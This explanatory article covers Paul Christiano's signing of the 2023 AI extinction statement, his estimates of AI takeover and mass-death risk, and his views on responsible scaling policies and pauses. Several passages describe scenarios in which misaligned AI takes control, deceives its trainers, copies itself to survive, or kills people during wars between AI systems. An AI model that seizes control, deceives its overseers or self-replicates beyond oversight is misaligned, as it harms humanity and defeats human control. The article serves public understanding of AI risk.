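# Paul Christiano's signing of the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

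## The 2023 statement and Christiano's signature

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence open letter about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures. One of them was Paul Christiano, an American researcher who works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. The 22-word sentence includes no probability estimate or policy proposal, so his signature alone is weak evidence of how large he thought the risk was or what he wanted done about it.

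Christiano earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and worked from 2017 to 2021 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he ran the language model alignment team. He is best known for co-developing reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer. Developers then train the first model to score well on that prediction. According to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, he led the research on the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early demonstration of the method. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and was still directing it in May 2023. *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a later biography from NIST, the US standards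 agency, describes ARC as a nonprofit that aims to align future machine learning systems. ARC's evaluations team, which worked on testing whether a model was dangerous, became METR in December 2023.

### The sentence and the names under it

The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The statement has no preamble or list of demands.

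The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained the statement's brevity on its *Statement on AI Risk* page. It said that people worried about the most severe risks found it hard to voice their concerns, and that a short sentence would make this easier. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, which means that each of them knows the others hold it and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now point to the list of signatories. In 2025, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* similarly described the aim as establishing a consensus about risks from AI. Within days of the statement's release, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and replied that his government was looking at the matter carefully.

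Goudarzi (2023) reported that day in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed at launch. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, headed the list. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the prize with them, did not sign. Other signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as philosophers, lawyers, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia. At least four of Christiano's five co-authors on the 2017 paper also signed, and by then they worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

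His own signature is not in doubt. CAIS's full list, in a copy from October 2024, has him under "AI Scientists" as "Director, Alignment Research Center". A capture of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from 31 May 2023 has the same entry, so he had signed by the day after the launch at the latest. (Anyone who looks for him in the shorter list that the Center for AI Safety was showing in January 2026 will not find him, but that version leaves out hundreds of other signatories as well.)

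The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked signatures by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The online form also sent each new signatory a message to confirm their email address. A false entry for a researcher as well known as Christiano would have had to pass that check and then stay up for sixteen months without him or anyone at ARC objecting. His name was still listed in October 2024, although his title was out of date because he had moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute that April.

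No public remark by Christiano about the act of signing has come to light.

### What a signatory agrees to

The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that there is such a risk. Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential risk is broader, because it also covers futures in which people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently ruined. Extinction also differs from AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back but do not necessarily kill everyone. The phrase does not specify how extinction would happen, so a signatory may have in mind an AI system that pursues its own goals or a terrorist who uses one to design a pathogen.

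"Mitigating" adds that people can reduce the risk, without specifying how. Technical research, regulation and a complete halt to development would all count. "Should be a global priority" is a claim about what the world ought to do, and a fairly modest one, because the wording is "a global priority" rather than "the global priority".

The statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI roughly alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even a low estimate of the risk is enough to accept this ranking. With about eight billion people alive, a simple count of expected deaths puts a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction at eight million. That is already the toll of a very bad pandemic, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. So a person who puts the risk at 0.1% can sign in good conscience, and so can a person who puts it at 90%. The statement also gives no date, so one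 signatory may expect the danger within ten years and another in the next century.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its executive director, signed the same 22-word statement as Christiano. Both were far more pessimistic than he was and wanted AI development stopped outright.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, signed the statement even though he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He explained his decision in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023, two days after the statement was released. He wrote that he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics seemed a low bar. The headlines surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison, and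 added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Schneier had in effect agreed with the second half of the sentence but not the first. The press release blurred the two halves. Its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", compared the size of the two dangers, whereas the signatories had agreed only on how much priority the dangers deserve.

A signature does not guarantee that the signatory believed in the risk the statement names. There is little reason to doubt that Christiano did, because a month earlier he had publicly estimated the probability that most humans die.

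### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on dangers from technology, had published a very different kind of letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By the institute's count, it eventually received 31,810 signatures.

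Each of those demands gave somebody a reason not to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the problem and asked for too little. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the story leading from one more training run to the death of everyone on Earth still had too many gaps for him to fill, and he invited readers to persuade him to sign.

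Christiano, Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky all signed the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in May 2023. The statement did not propose a policy, and it is hard to imagine one that Altman and Yudkowsky would both have supported that spring.

It is unclear whether Christiano signed the March letter. If he did not, that would be only weak evidence that he opposed a pause, since Yudkowsky declined to sign because he wanted a much longer one. Absence from the CAIS list is also weak evidence of disagreement. In a comment on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the sentence, one reader wondered how much to infer from the absence of Meta and other large firms. The organisers' contacts might not have extended to those firms, or company policy might have kept staff from signing. LeCun did disagree, but the evidence for that is his public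 statements rather than his absence from the list.

### Objections to the statement

The statement could be criticized as advertising for the companies whose heads signed it, since a product that might end the world must be powerful. The heads of large AI companies may also welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The list of signatories is partial evidence against this criticism. The Center for AI Safety collected the names of many academics, including professors of philosophy and physics with little to gain from promoting an AI product, though their presence does not clear the executives. Meta's absence is also hard to explain this way, since Meta had as much to gain from such publicity as its competitors.

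The commercial version of the charge largely doesn't apply to Christiano, because ARC was a nonprofit and sold no AI models. He did have ties to the companies. He had spent four years at OpenAI, his former co-authors held senior posts at three leading labs, and he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's board. ARC's evaluations team also needed access to companies' models to test them, and demand for such tests grows when governments worry about dangerous AI. A milder version of the charge therefore does apply, because people who study a danger gain money and influence when others come to fear it. But that is just as true of epidemiologists, and it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Christiano had also built his career around the problem well before the statement made it respectable.

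A more substantial complaint concerns present harms. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that most signatories probably think runaway AI is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. If so, more urgent risks deserve more weight. Existing systems already do concentrated harm, they wrote, and will worsen inequality and help governments and companies to undermine freedom. Schneier quoted the passage with approval. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had anticipated the point in its press release, saying that industry and governments should grapple with misinformation and malicious use now, and "also seriously confront" the possibility that future systems threaten human existence.

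Legislators have limited time, and "priority" means little if everything is one, so "do both" is an incomplete answer. Still, the critics' argument rests on a guess about what most signatories believe, and the list of signatures can't be used to check it because the statement mentions no date. The complaint has some force against Christiano in particular, because ARC's theoretical research was about future systems, and someone who thinks that talent belongs elsewhere can fairly say so. But his work on human feedback shaped the chatbots that people were already using in 2023.

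The statement was also vague. Fortune pointed out that Altman, who had faulted the March letter for its lack of nuance, had now signed a text of 22 words. Other readers asked what "extinction" covered, since public discussion of AI risk ranged from deepfakes to autonomous weapons to engineered pathogens. One suggested that CAIS should have listed the dangers separately and asked every signatory to rate the probability of each, which would have been far more informative but would probably have drawn far fewer names. The defence of the vague version is that CAIS wanted broad support, and every added clause loses signatories, as had just happened with the March letter.

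The defence works for CAIS's purposes, but it means accepting that the sentence doesn't show how the signatories' views differ. For most of them, there is little other evidence of what they think. Christiano, however, had given separate probabilities for different outcomes a month earlier, in April 2023.

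## How likely Christiano thought extinction was in 2023

On 27 April 2023 Christiano published a post about his views on "doom" on the forum LessWrong. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI (AI able to make human labour obsolete) and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period. The post gives no separate figure for extinction, but the 20% is a rough upper limit.

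He wrote it largely because people had misread some numbers he gave in a podcast interview, Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), released five days earlier. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) reports that he told the hosts there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also spoke of a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) conflated this second figure with the chance of humanity being destroyed. Yet the same article quotes Christiano explaining that he expected technology to speed up enormously within about a year of the first really important AI systems, so many later disasters would feel like AI problems because they came so soon afterwards. Both articles appeared on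 3 May, six days after he had tried to correct the misreading.

### The three estimates

Christiano's post distinguished dying from having a bad future. In a takeover as he defined it, the AI systems in control neither share human values nor care a lot about helping people. He said such a future might not be terrible, but expected it to be pretty bad on average. He also distinguished dying from AI from dying of something else shortly afterwards, for instance in a war fought with weapons that AI helped invent. He would not call those deaths "from AI", but doubted that most people would find the distinction comforting.

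The 22% for takeover is the sum of two guesses. He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, counting anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. He gave the other 7% to the possibility that those systems do not take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover happens later.

The 20% for most humans dying consists of 11% through takeover and 9% through other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. To reach 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, he took the whole 22% for takeover, added the 9%, and added another 15% for everything else that could go permanently wrong while technology was changing so fast. His examples were a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments and humanity driving itself crazy. Someone who added 22, 20 and 15 would get 57%, because the 11% of cases in which a takeover kills most people would then count twice. Splitting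 his numbers into outcomes that don't overlap avoids this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans are still alive after ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9% |
| No takeover and no mass death, but the future is ruined in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The 11% for a takeover that most people survive comes from subtraction and is only approximate. Christiano applied a ten-year limit to the deaths and to the 46%, but not to the takeover figure. When a reader asked about this, he answered that nearly all the takeover risk fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to make the distinction. Some of the people who survive the takeover could also die later.

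Christiano gave bad outcomes a 46% probability, and outcomes with AI systems in charge make up 22 percentage points of that, which is less than half. "AI ends in doom" is therefore a poor name for the 46%. One commenter asked what to call it, since on Christiano's own account most of it wasn't "from AI".

He hedged these estimates heavily, saying they were best guesses and did not come from a model. He joked that readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". Rounding to one significant figure turns both his 22% for takeover and his 15% for takeover by human-built systems into 20%, and he was claiming less precision than that. He added that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new. Only the 15% for human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

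Another commenter independently estimated a 24% chance of takeover and suspected that the closeness of the two estimates mostly showed how uninformative such numbers are. Christiano more or less agreed, saying his percentages added little to his basic view that takeover is a real possibility and not far-fetched, that a lot will happen in the decade after powerful AI, and that the world is fairly robust against extinction but not against losing control.

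When a reader asked, Christiano explained that by "most" humans he meant more than half. His 20% therefore includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as one that killed five billion people and left three billion. It is hard to say how much of the 20% is extinction. For deaths without a takeover, he admitted that he had treated "most humans die" and "humanity goes extinct" as nearly the same thing. He thought this was close to true but wasn't sure. He gave no breakdown for deaths in a takeover. One reader later guessed that fewer than 70% of the cases in which most people die would leave no survivors, which would put extinction below 14%.

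Christiano also said the 20% was fairly close to the share of humanity he expected to die, averaged over all outcomes. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 200 times the toll of a very bad pandemic.

### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

Christiano thought that in only about half of AI takeovers would most people die within ten years. Many people who worried about AI considered this far too optimistic, and he debated it that spring with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

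Ten days before Christiano's post, Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, set out the case that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Living things contain energy it could use. Even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect its light. And people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that threatened the first, so removing them would be prudent. Soares accepted that an AI that cared about people would spare them, much as people still keep horses they no longer need for transport. But he thought that getting an AI to care even slightly was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

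Christiano replied in the comments that a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions, "but it's more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI roughly a billionth to a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion into space by about a month. If so, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for an AI to spare them. He estimated a trillionth of humanity's own resources at about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most of the people concerned don't believe in.

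He had another, stranger reason. A civilisation that kept control of its AI could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated its makers, and reward the AIs that treat their makers kindly. An AI that can't rule out being in such a simulation has a reason to be kind, and would give up very little by being kind. Christiano later said that he gave arguments of this kind more weight than simple kindness. Soares said that a related argument had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

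Christiano went as high as 50% mostly because of the risk of conflict between AI systems. A few days' delay would hardly matter to an AI civilisation, but it could make one AI system lose a war against another, and systems in that position might wreck the Earth's climate or seize what humans need to live. He thought this was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Weaker systems might also kill a great many people while taking power, either by carrying out threats or because they had no gentler way to make sure of winning. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for their resources.

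Soares confirmed that he didn't think about the question much. He doubted that there would be long wars over resources, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but thought it might then replace humans with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing them. He also protested that his post only explained what an indifferent AI would do. That is a fair description of the post, but the dispute was over whether a real AI would be indifferent.

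The argument resumed around the time of the extinction statement, under Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argued that wanting other beings to flourish in their own way is a human value that AI systems won't acquire automatically. Christiano objected to the implication that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for raw material, but not to the narrower claim itself. He estimated that humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, would give well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would be a million times less kind than humans, since developers reward models for treating people well and the models learn by imitating humans, who have at least some kindness. He did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while humans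 were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter, and enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would remove it.

Soares answered that there are many ways to care about what a weaker creature wants, and that most of them end badly for the creature. An AI that simply granted people's wishes might leave only the most careful wishers alive and well. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would try to improve it rather than give it what it asked for. Christiano thought ordinary people trying to help somebody would notice if that person hated the plan, and would try something else. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the idea that an AI might keep people around and warp them instead of killing them, although he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

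Another participant gave a less comfortable example. He loathed factory farming and would spend much of what he had to end it, yet he wouldn't miss chickens in a world that had none. People do care about animals, but they regularly put a modest saving on food first. Christiano's case therefore depends on an AI gaining almost nothing by killing people, and it might gain more than that in the war between AI systems that he feared most. Neither man had any measurements to go on. The 50% is best read as an admission that nobody knew, and it is a more sensible answer than near-certainty in either direction.

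Christiano wanted people to stop arguing so confidently that an AI takeover means death. He called a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable guess. A commenter objected that 95% was almost twice as alarming, and that readers might imagine the outcomes in which people survive as pleasant little utopias. Christiano partly agreed, saying that losing control with a 50% chance of death was perhaps 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance. He thought this difference mattered far less than whether people believed that any of it could happen.

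In a comment under his April post, Christiano wrote that it mattered whether the chance that "we all literally die" was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it didn't make very much difference to his personal priorities. He had told Soares that billions of deaths were unacceptable at any of those odds, and that he also cared a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover could prevent even if everyone survived.

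### How much effort could change the odds

There is little point in prioritizing a large risk unless work on it can change the odds. Christiano's headline numbers don't show how much difference such work makes, because they already assume that people try to prevent a takeover. In the comments, he also estimated what would happen if they didn't.

A commenter had put the chance of disaster above 95% without effective intervention, arguing that building a highly capable AI seems somewhat easier than aligning one. Christiano first answered that he would give takeover perhaps 50% with no policy effort at all, compared with his estimate of 22%. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50% was for takeover by systems that humans build, with no effort to avoid it, and should be compared with 15%. He thought the risk would climb to 80 or 90% if people continued to make no effort indefinitely.

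On these guesses, the effort he expected would cut the risk of takeover by 35 percentage points, or 70%. Since he thought about half of takeovers would kill billions of people, that is very roughly a one-in-six chance of averting mass death. Few other projects would have a similar chance of saving so many lives. Further effort would have to reduce the remaining 15%, so that figure is more relevant to anyone deciding whether to add to the effort already expected.

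The comparison is imprecise because nobody can say what "no effort" means, which Christiano called a "pretty serious ambiguity". It's hard to say where ordinary product development stops and an effort to avoid takeover begins. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems that do as they are told, and their staff would worry about safety even if no government did. Christiano thought these motives might be enough to solve the problem, which is why his figure without any policy was as low as 50%.

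The gap between his 50% and the commenter's 95% also overstates their disagreement, because they made different assumptions. The commenter explained that the 95% was for a case in which people tried various measures and these proved insufficient, which makes failure very likely almost by definition. Christiano gave his 50% on the assumption that nobody tried, and left open whether trying was necessary.

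Christiano and the commenter still disagreed. The commenter expected that, perhaps within a few years, a small team could secretly create a superintelligence without huge resources. They thought that aligning it would be much harder than building it, that many builders wouldn't notice the difficulty, and that only "massive and draconian" intervention could reliably prevent disaster. Christiano replied that he had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be". He didn't know whether models would learn to deceive their trainers, whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much useful work AI could do before it was able to take over. He said that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover estimates, which would bring the 22% to 44%. But he had equally little sympathy for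 that confidence and for certainty that the problem was imaginary or easy.

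## What policy Christiano supported in 2023

Christiano published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on 24 October 2023, almost five months after the statement appeared. He wanted AI developers to adopt responsible scaling policies and governments to regulate the developers as well. He thought a long, enforced, worldwide pause in AI development would reduce the risk further, but he did not campaign for one because it would have significant drawbacks and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger.

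### How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's commitment to add specified protections, or stop, when its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. The developer tests its models for a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and compares the result with a threshold it published in advance. Work continues until the next test if the model is below the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have the promised protections in place or stop until it does, which makes the policy a conditional pause. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds that outsiders should be able to check whether a developer keeps its promises, and that nobody should rewrite the policy in a hurry or in secret.

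Christiano's example was the policy that Anthropic (2023) had put into effect on 19 September. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk that somebody deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or by succeeding at half of a list of tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help. A commenter who had helped to draft the test procedure stressed that one success in ten attempts would count as a pass, and that testers would spend about $1,000 on computing power for each task. A model would therefore reach ASL-3 this way well before it could do the tasks reliably.

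For ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised enough security that attackers other than states would be unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and states could steal them only at significant expense. It also promised not to release such a model until expert testers had tried and failed to get help from it with causing a catastrophe. If the company became able to build more capable models before it had the matching protections, it would pause training or delay the release. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

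Christiano called Anthropic's policy a significant step in the right direction. He thought the ASL-3 threshold was well over 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he found the tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and said that nobody had yet laid out proper security audits. Changes to the policy required only publication and the approval of Anthropic's board, and he wanted independent oversight of them. In the comments he said that there was a small but real risk even below ASL-3, and that he would have voted for a lower threshold or for stricter protections on any model bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released that February.

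Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others. That November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called pausing development "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

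Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals with developing the framework behind the 2023 policy, so he was not a detached reviewer of it. He did not mention in the post that he was also a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The British government had appointed him in September to the advisory board of its Frontier AI Taskforce, so he could also advise at least one regulator. These ties don't make his assessment wrong, but they are a reason to trust his criticisms more than his praise.

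### Regulation and a global pause

Christiano thought developers were unprepared for very powerful AI because they lacked the scientific understanding to release superhuman systems without considerable risk and the security even to train them safely. If protections did not improve, he thought the question would be "when rather than if" to pause. He wrote that the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. But he considered the current risk low enough that a company or country could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to growing danger, which a good responsible scaling policy (RSP) was meant to provide.

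One commenter, who agreed with almost everything else in the post, accepted this defence for a single company but not for the world. The commenter thought there was perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and further training would remove the key limits of existing models, and that anyone who ran the world would not take that chance by building bigger models.

Christiano thought voluntary policies were not enough, because some companies would not adopt them, oversight would probably be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. He wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. It might require extra protections before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast the computing power behind the leading models could grow, so that society had more time to adapt. Such measures would often cause temporary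 pauses, even if no law mentioned a pause.

He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make such laws easier to pass, by showing regulators what companies already managed to do and getting politicians used to the idea that AI needs serious precautions. He said he would have had "significant reservations" about RSPs if he had expected the opposite. His prediction has partly come true. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require leading developers to publish such frameworks. But the company also complained that governments had moved slowly on safety, and requiring developers to publish a framework is much weaker than requiring them to have protections in place before training.

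The global pause Christiano described would be long and effectively enforced, and it would stop both frontier AI development and the production of some computing hardware. Otherwise, factories would keep making chips during the pause, and developers could use the larger supply to catch up very quickly when it ended. The March letter did not ask for a halt to chip production. Christiano thought that stopping large training runs only in the West, while chip production continued, might do good or harm, since it could also drive AI development into countries with laxer rules.

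A critic in the comments called the hardware argument poorly grounded because AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical parallel for such a catch-up, and because the race to train bigger models was itself drawing investment into chips. The lack of parallels is weak evidence, since there are few comparable cases. The point about investment is stronger, because a halt to training might reduce demand for chips even without a ban on making them. That would weaken Christiano's worry without removing it, since manufacturers might keep making chips in anticipation of the halt ending.

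Christiano thought the obstacle to such a pause was political, because the world was not "unified around the priority of minimizing global catastrophic risk". He also thought a pause would have major downsides and did not want it to be the only option under discussion. He thought RSPs could get "most of the benefit" while appealing to people who disagreed with him about the danger.

All of this is compatible with the statement he had signed in May, which called for making the risk a global priority, but not necessarily the top one. The global pause Christiano favored depended on the world putting the reduction of catastrophic risk first, which is a far bigger demand. A person can think the risk deserves priority and still settle for the strongest measure others are likely to accept.

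### The claim of a tenfold cut in risk

Christiano wrote that a very good responsible scaling policy (RSP), if developers implemented it effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in the risk. He expected that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would appear before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to stop.

Even so, he thought a lot of risk would remain. He conceded that people could reasonably object to private companies causing "a 1% risk of extinction" and calling it responsible. If the 1% is what remains after a tenfold cut, the risk beforehand was about 10%, close to the 11% he had given in April for a takeover in which most people die. He did not state this himself, so it is only a hint at his estimate of extinction risk.

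A commenter found the tenfold claim "wild". Whether AI goes well, this person argued, depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and the difficulty probably lies outside the range that normal levels of effort can cover. Even perfect tests would buy a pause of only a few years. The commenter expected a strong international treaty to lower the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. (In March 2026 the commenter added a note disowning that forecast.)

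Christiano replied that if alignment proved extremely difficult, a very good RSP would require a much longer pause than that. He was "absolutely imagining" international coordination to regulate AI, rather than a handful of companies keeping promises. The tenfold figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of danger before a catastrophe, assuming very good implementation. He didn't know whether the world would manage to pause even with that evidence. He thought almost all the risk came from failing to deal with dangers people had already noticed.

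He also thought a long halt would achieve more than the commenter allowed. He expected a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years over safety to put far more effort than usual into the problem, and he thought the gap between low and high effort was perhaps a thousandfold. If that effort failed, he saw a significant chance, perhaps 50%, of delaying AI development for many years, long enough for other technologies or better institutions to arrive first.

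The commenter also doubted on general grounds that any policy could have such a large effect. Someone replied that strict rules might have cut harm tenfold or more in nuclear power, medicines and workplace safety, citing figures that put the Dutch rate of fatal accidents at work at about one-seventeenth of the American rate. The commenter withdrew the general argument and raised their estimate of the reduction from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25, which would remove 20% of the risk, compared with 90% for Christiano's tenfold cut.

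Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing on what "very good" meant. Christiano said that standards had to flag more than 90% of unsafe systems, but did not have to identify safe systems reliably. He pictured a good deal of political will, though significantly less than an immediate global moratorium would need, and export controls on countries that refused to join. The commenter accepted that this might match the top 5% of realistic outcomes, and admitted having wrongly assumed that countries would join only voluntarily. The commenter still wanted a threshold higher than 90%, which would make the pause longer, and worried that people would keep improving openly available models after their release. The two continued to disagree most about how likely a great deal of extra effort was to solve alignment. The commenter first thought a thousandfold increase in effort would remove no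 more than about 5% of the risk, and later revised that to perhaps 20%. Christiano strongly disagreed that so much effort and a pause of many years could achieve so little.

Under these conditions, the tenfold claim is mostly about detection, because if the whole world stops whenever the tests show danger, most of the remaining risk comes from dangers the tests miss. Christiano gave no probability for implementation that good, so the claim is little help in estimating how much RSPs would reduce the risk in practice. If the probability were 20%, for example, and any weaker implementation achieved nothing, the expected reduction in risk would be 18%.

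Later experience also counts against the expectation of clear evidence. Anthropic reported in 2026 that pre-set capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The company put the stronger protections in place as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

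Other commenters asked about dangers the tests would not look for. One thought the possibility of an unforeseen catastrophe justified stopping, because developers would only solve the problems they knew about. Christiano agreed that the concern was valid, but said "you don't get to move the burden of proof by fiat." Before a developer stopped, he argued, somebody would have to persuade governments and companies that such a catastrophe could happen.

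Another commenter asked about the 15% chance Christiano had given in April to humanity ruining its future in some way other than a takeover or mass death. Christiano answered that he didn't think an RSP could address those risks, and that very few AI policies would. Cutting the other risks tenfold would lower his 46% estimate for an irreversibly damaged future to about 18%, a reduction of roughly 60%. He also doubted that a pause would help much with the 15%, because so few people were working on those problems.

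### The "loudest silence"

That same week, Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs as Gabe, both of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed moratoriums with politicians, investors and safety researchers. They wrote that too many of these people thought it would be great to stop progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), but argued in public only for what seemed feasible. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, which by their definition includes hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever the intention.

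Leahy and Gabe thought that praising RSPs while saying nothing about stopping did practical as well as moral damage. Politicians who heard experts do this would conclude that there was an acceptable way to continue, and that only a small minority wanted a halt. Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and ARC had described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe also thought that everyone who kept quiet made it harder for others to speak up. They singled out Christiano as "the loudest silence" and wrote that his RSPs "are being used to safety-wash scaling", making continued scaling look safer than it is. They added that he could easily prove them wrong by writing publicly that a saner world would stop.

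Leahy and Gabe's charge that Christiano had stayed silent was out of date almost as soon as they made it, whatever its merits before then. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted his passage on a global pause and pointed out that he had posted it there that day, adding that Leahy and Gabe could not have known. Christiano had also called an immediate pause the safest action in an ideal world, which is very nearly what they wanted him to say.

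The complaint about safety-washing does not depend on Christiano's silence, and he answered it only in part. He agreed that it was bad if the word "responsible" gave a false sense of security, and he was willing to drop the name. One commenter replied that "scaling" was the worse word, because it presumed that scaling would continue. Another pointed out that Amazon had recently promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave the company a strong incentive to decide that its latest model had not reached ASL-3. Christiano thought outsiders did not need to trust a company's motives. They could ask whether its policy would work and whether anyone had verified it, then press the company to do better or the government to demand more. That answer is reasonable if outsiders can check, but he had himself listed audits and independent oversight among the things Anthropic's policy still lacked.

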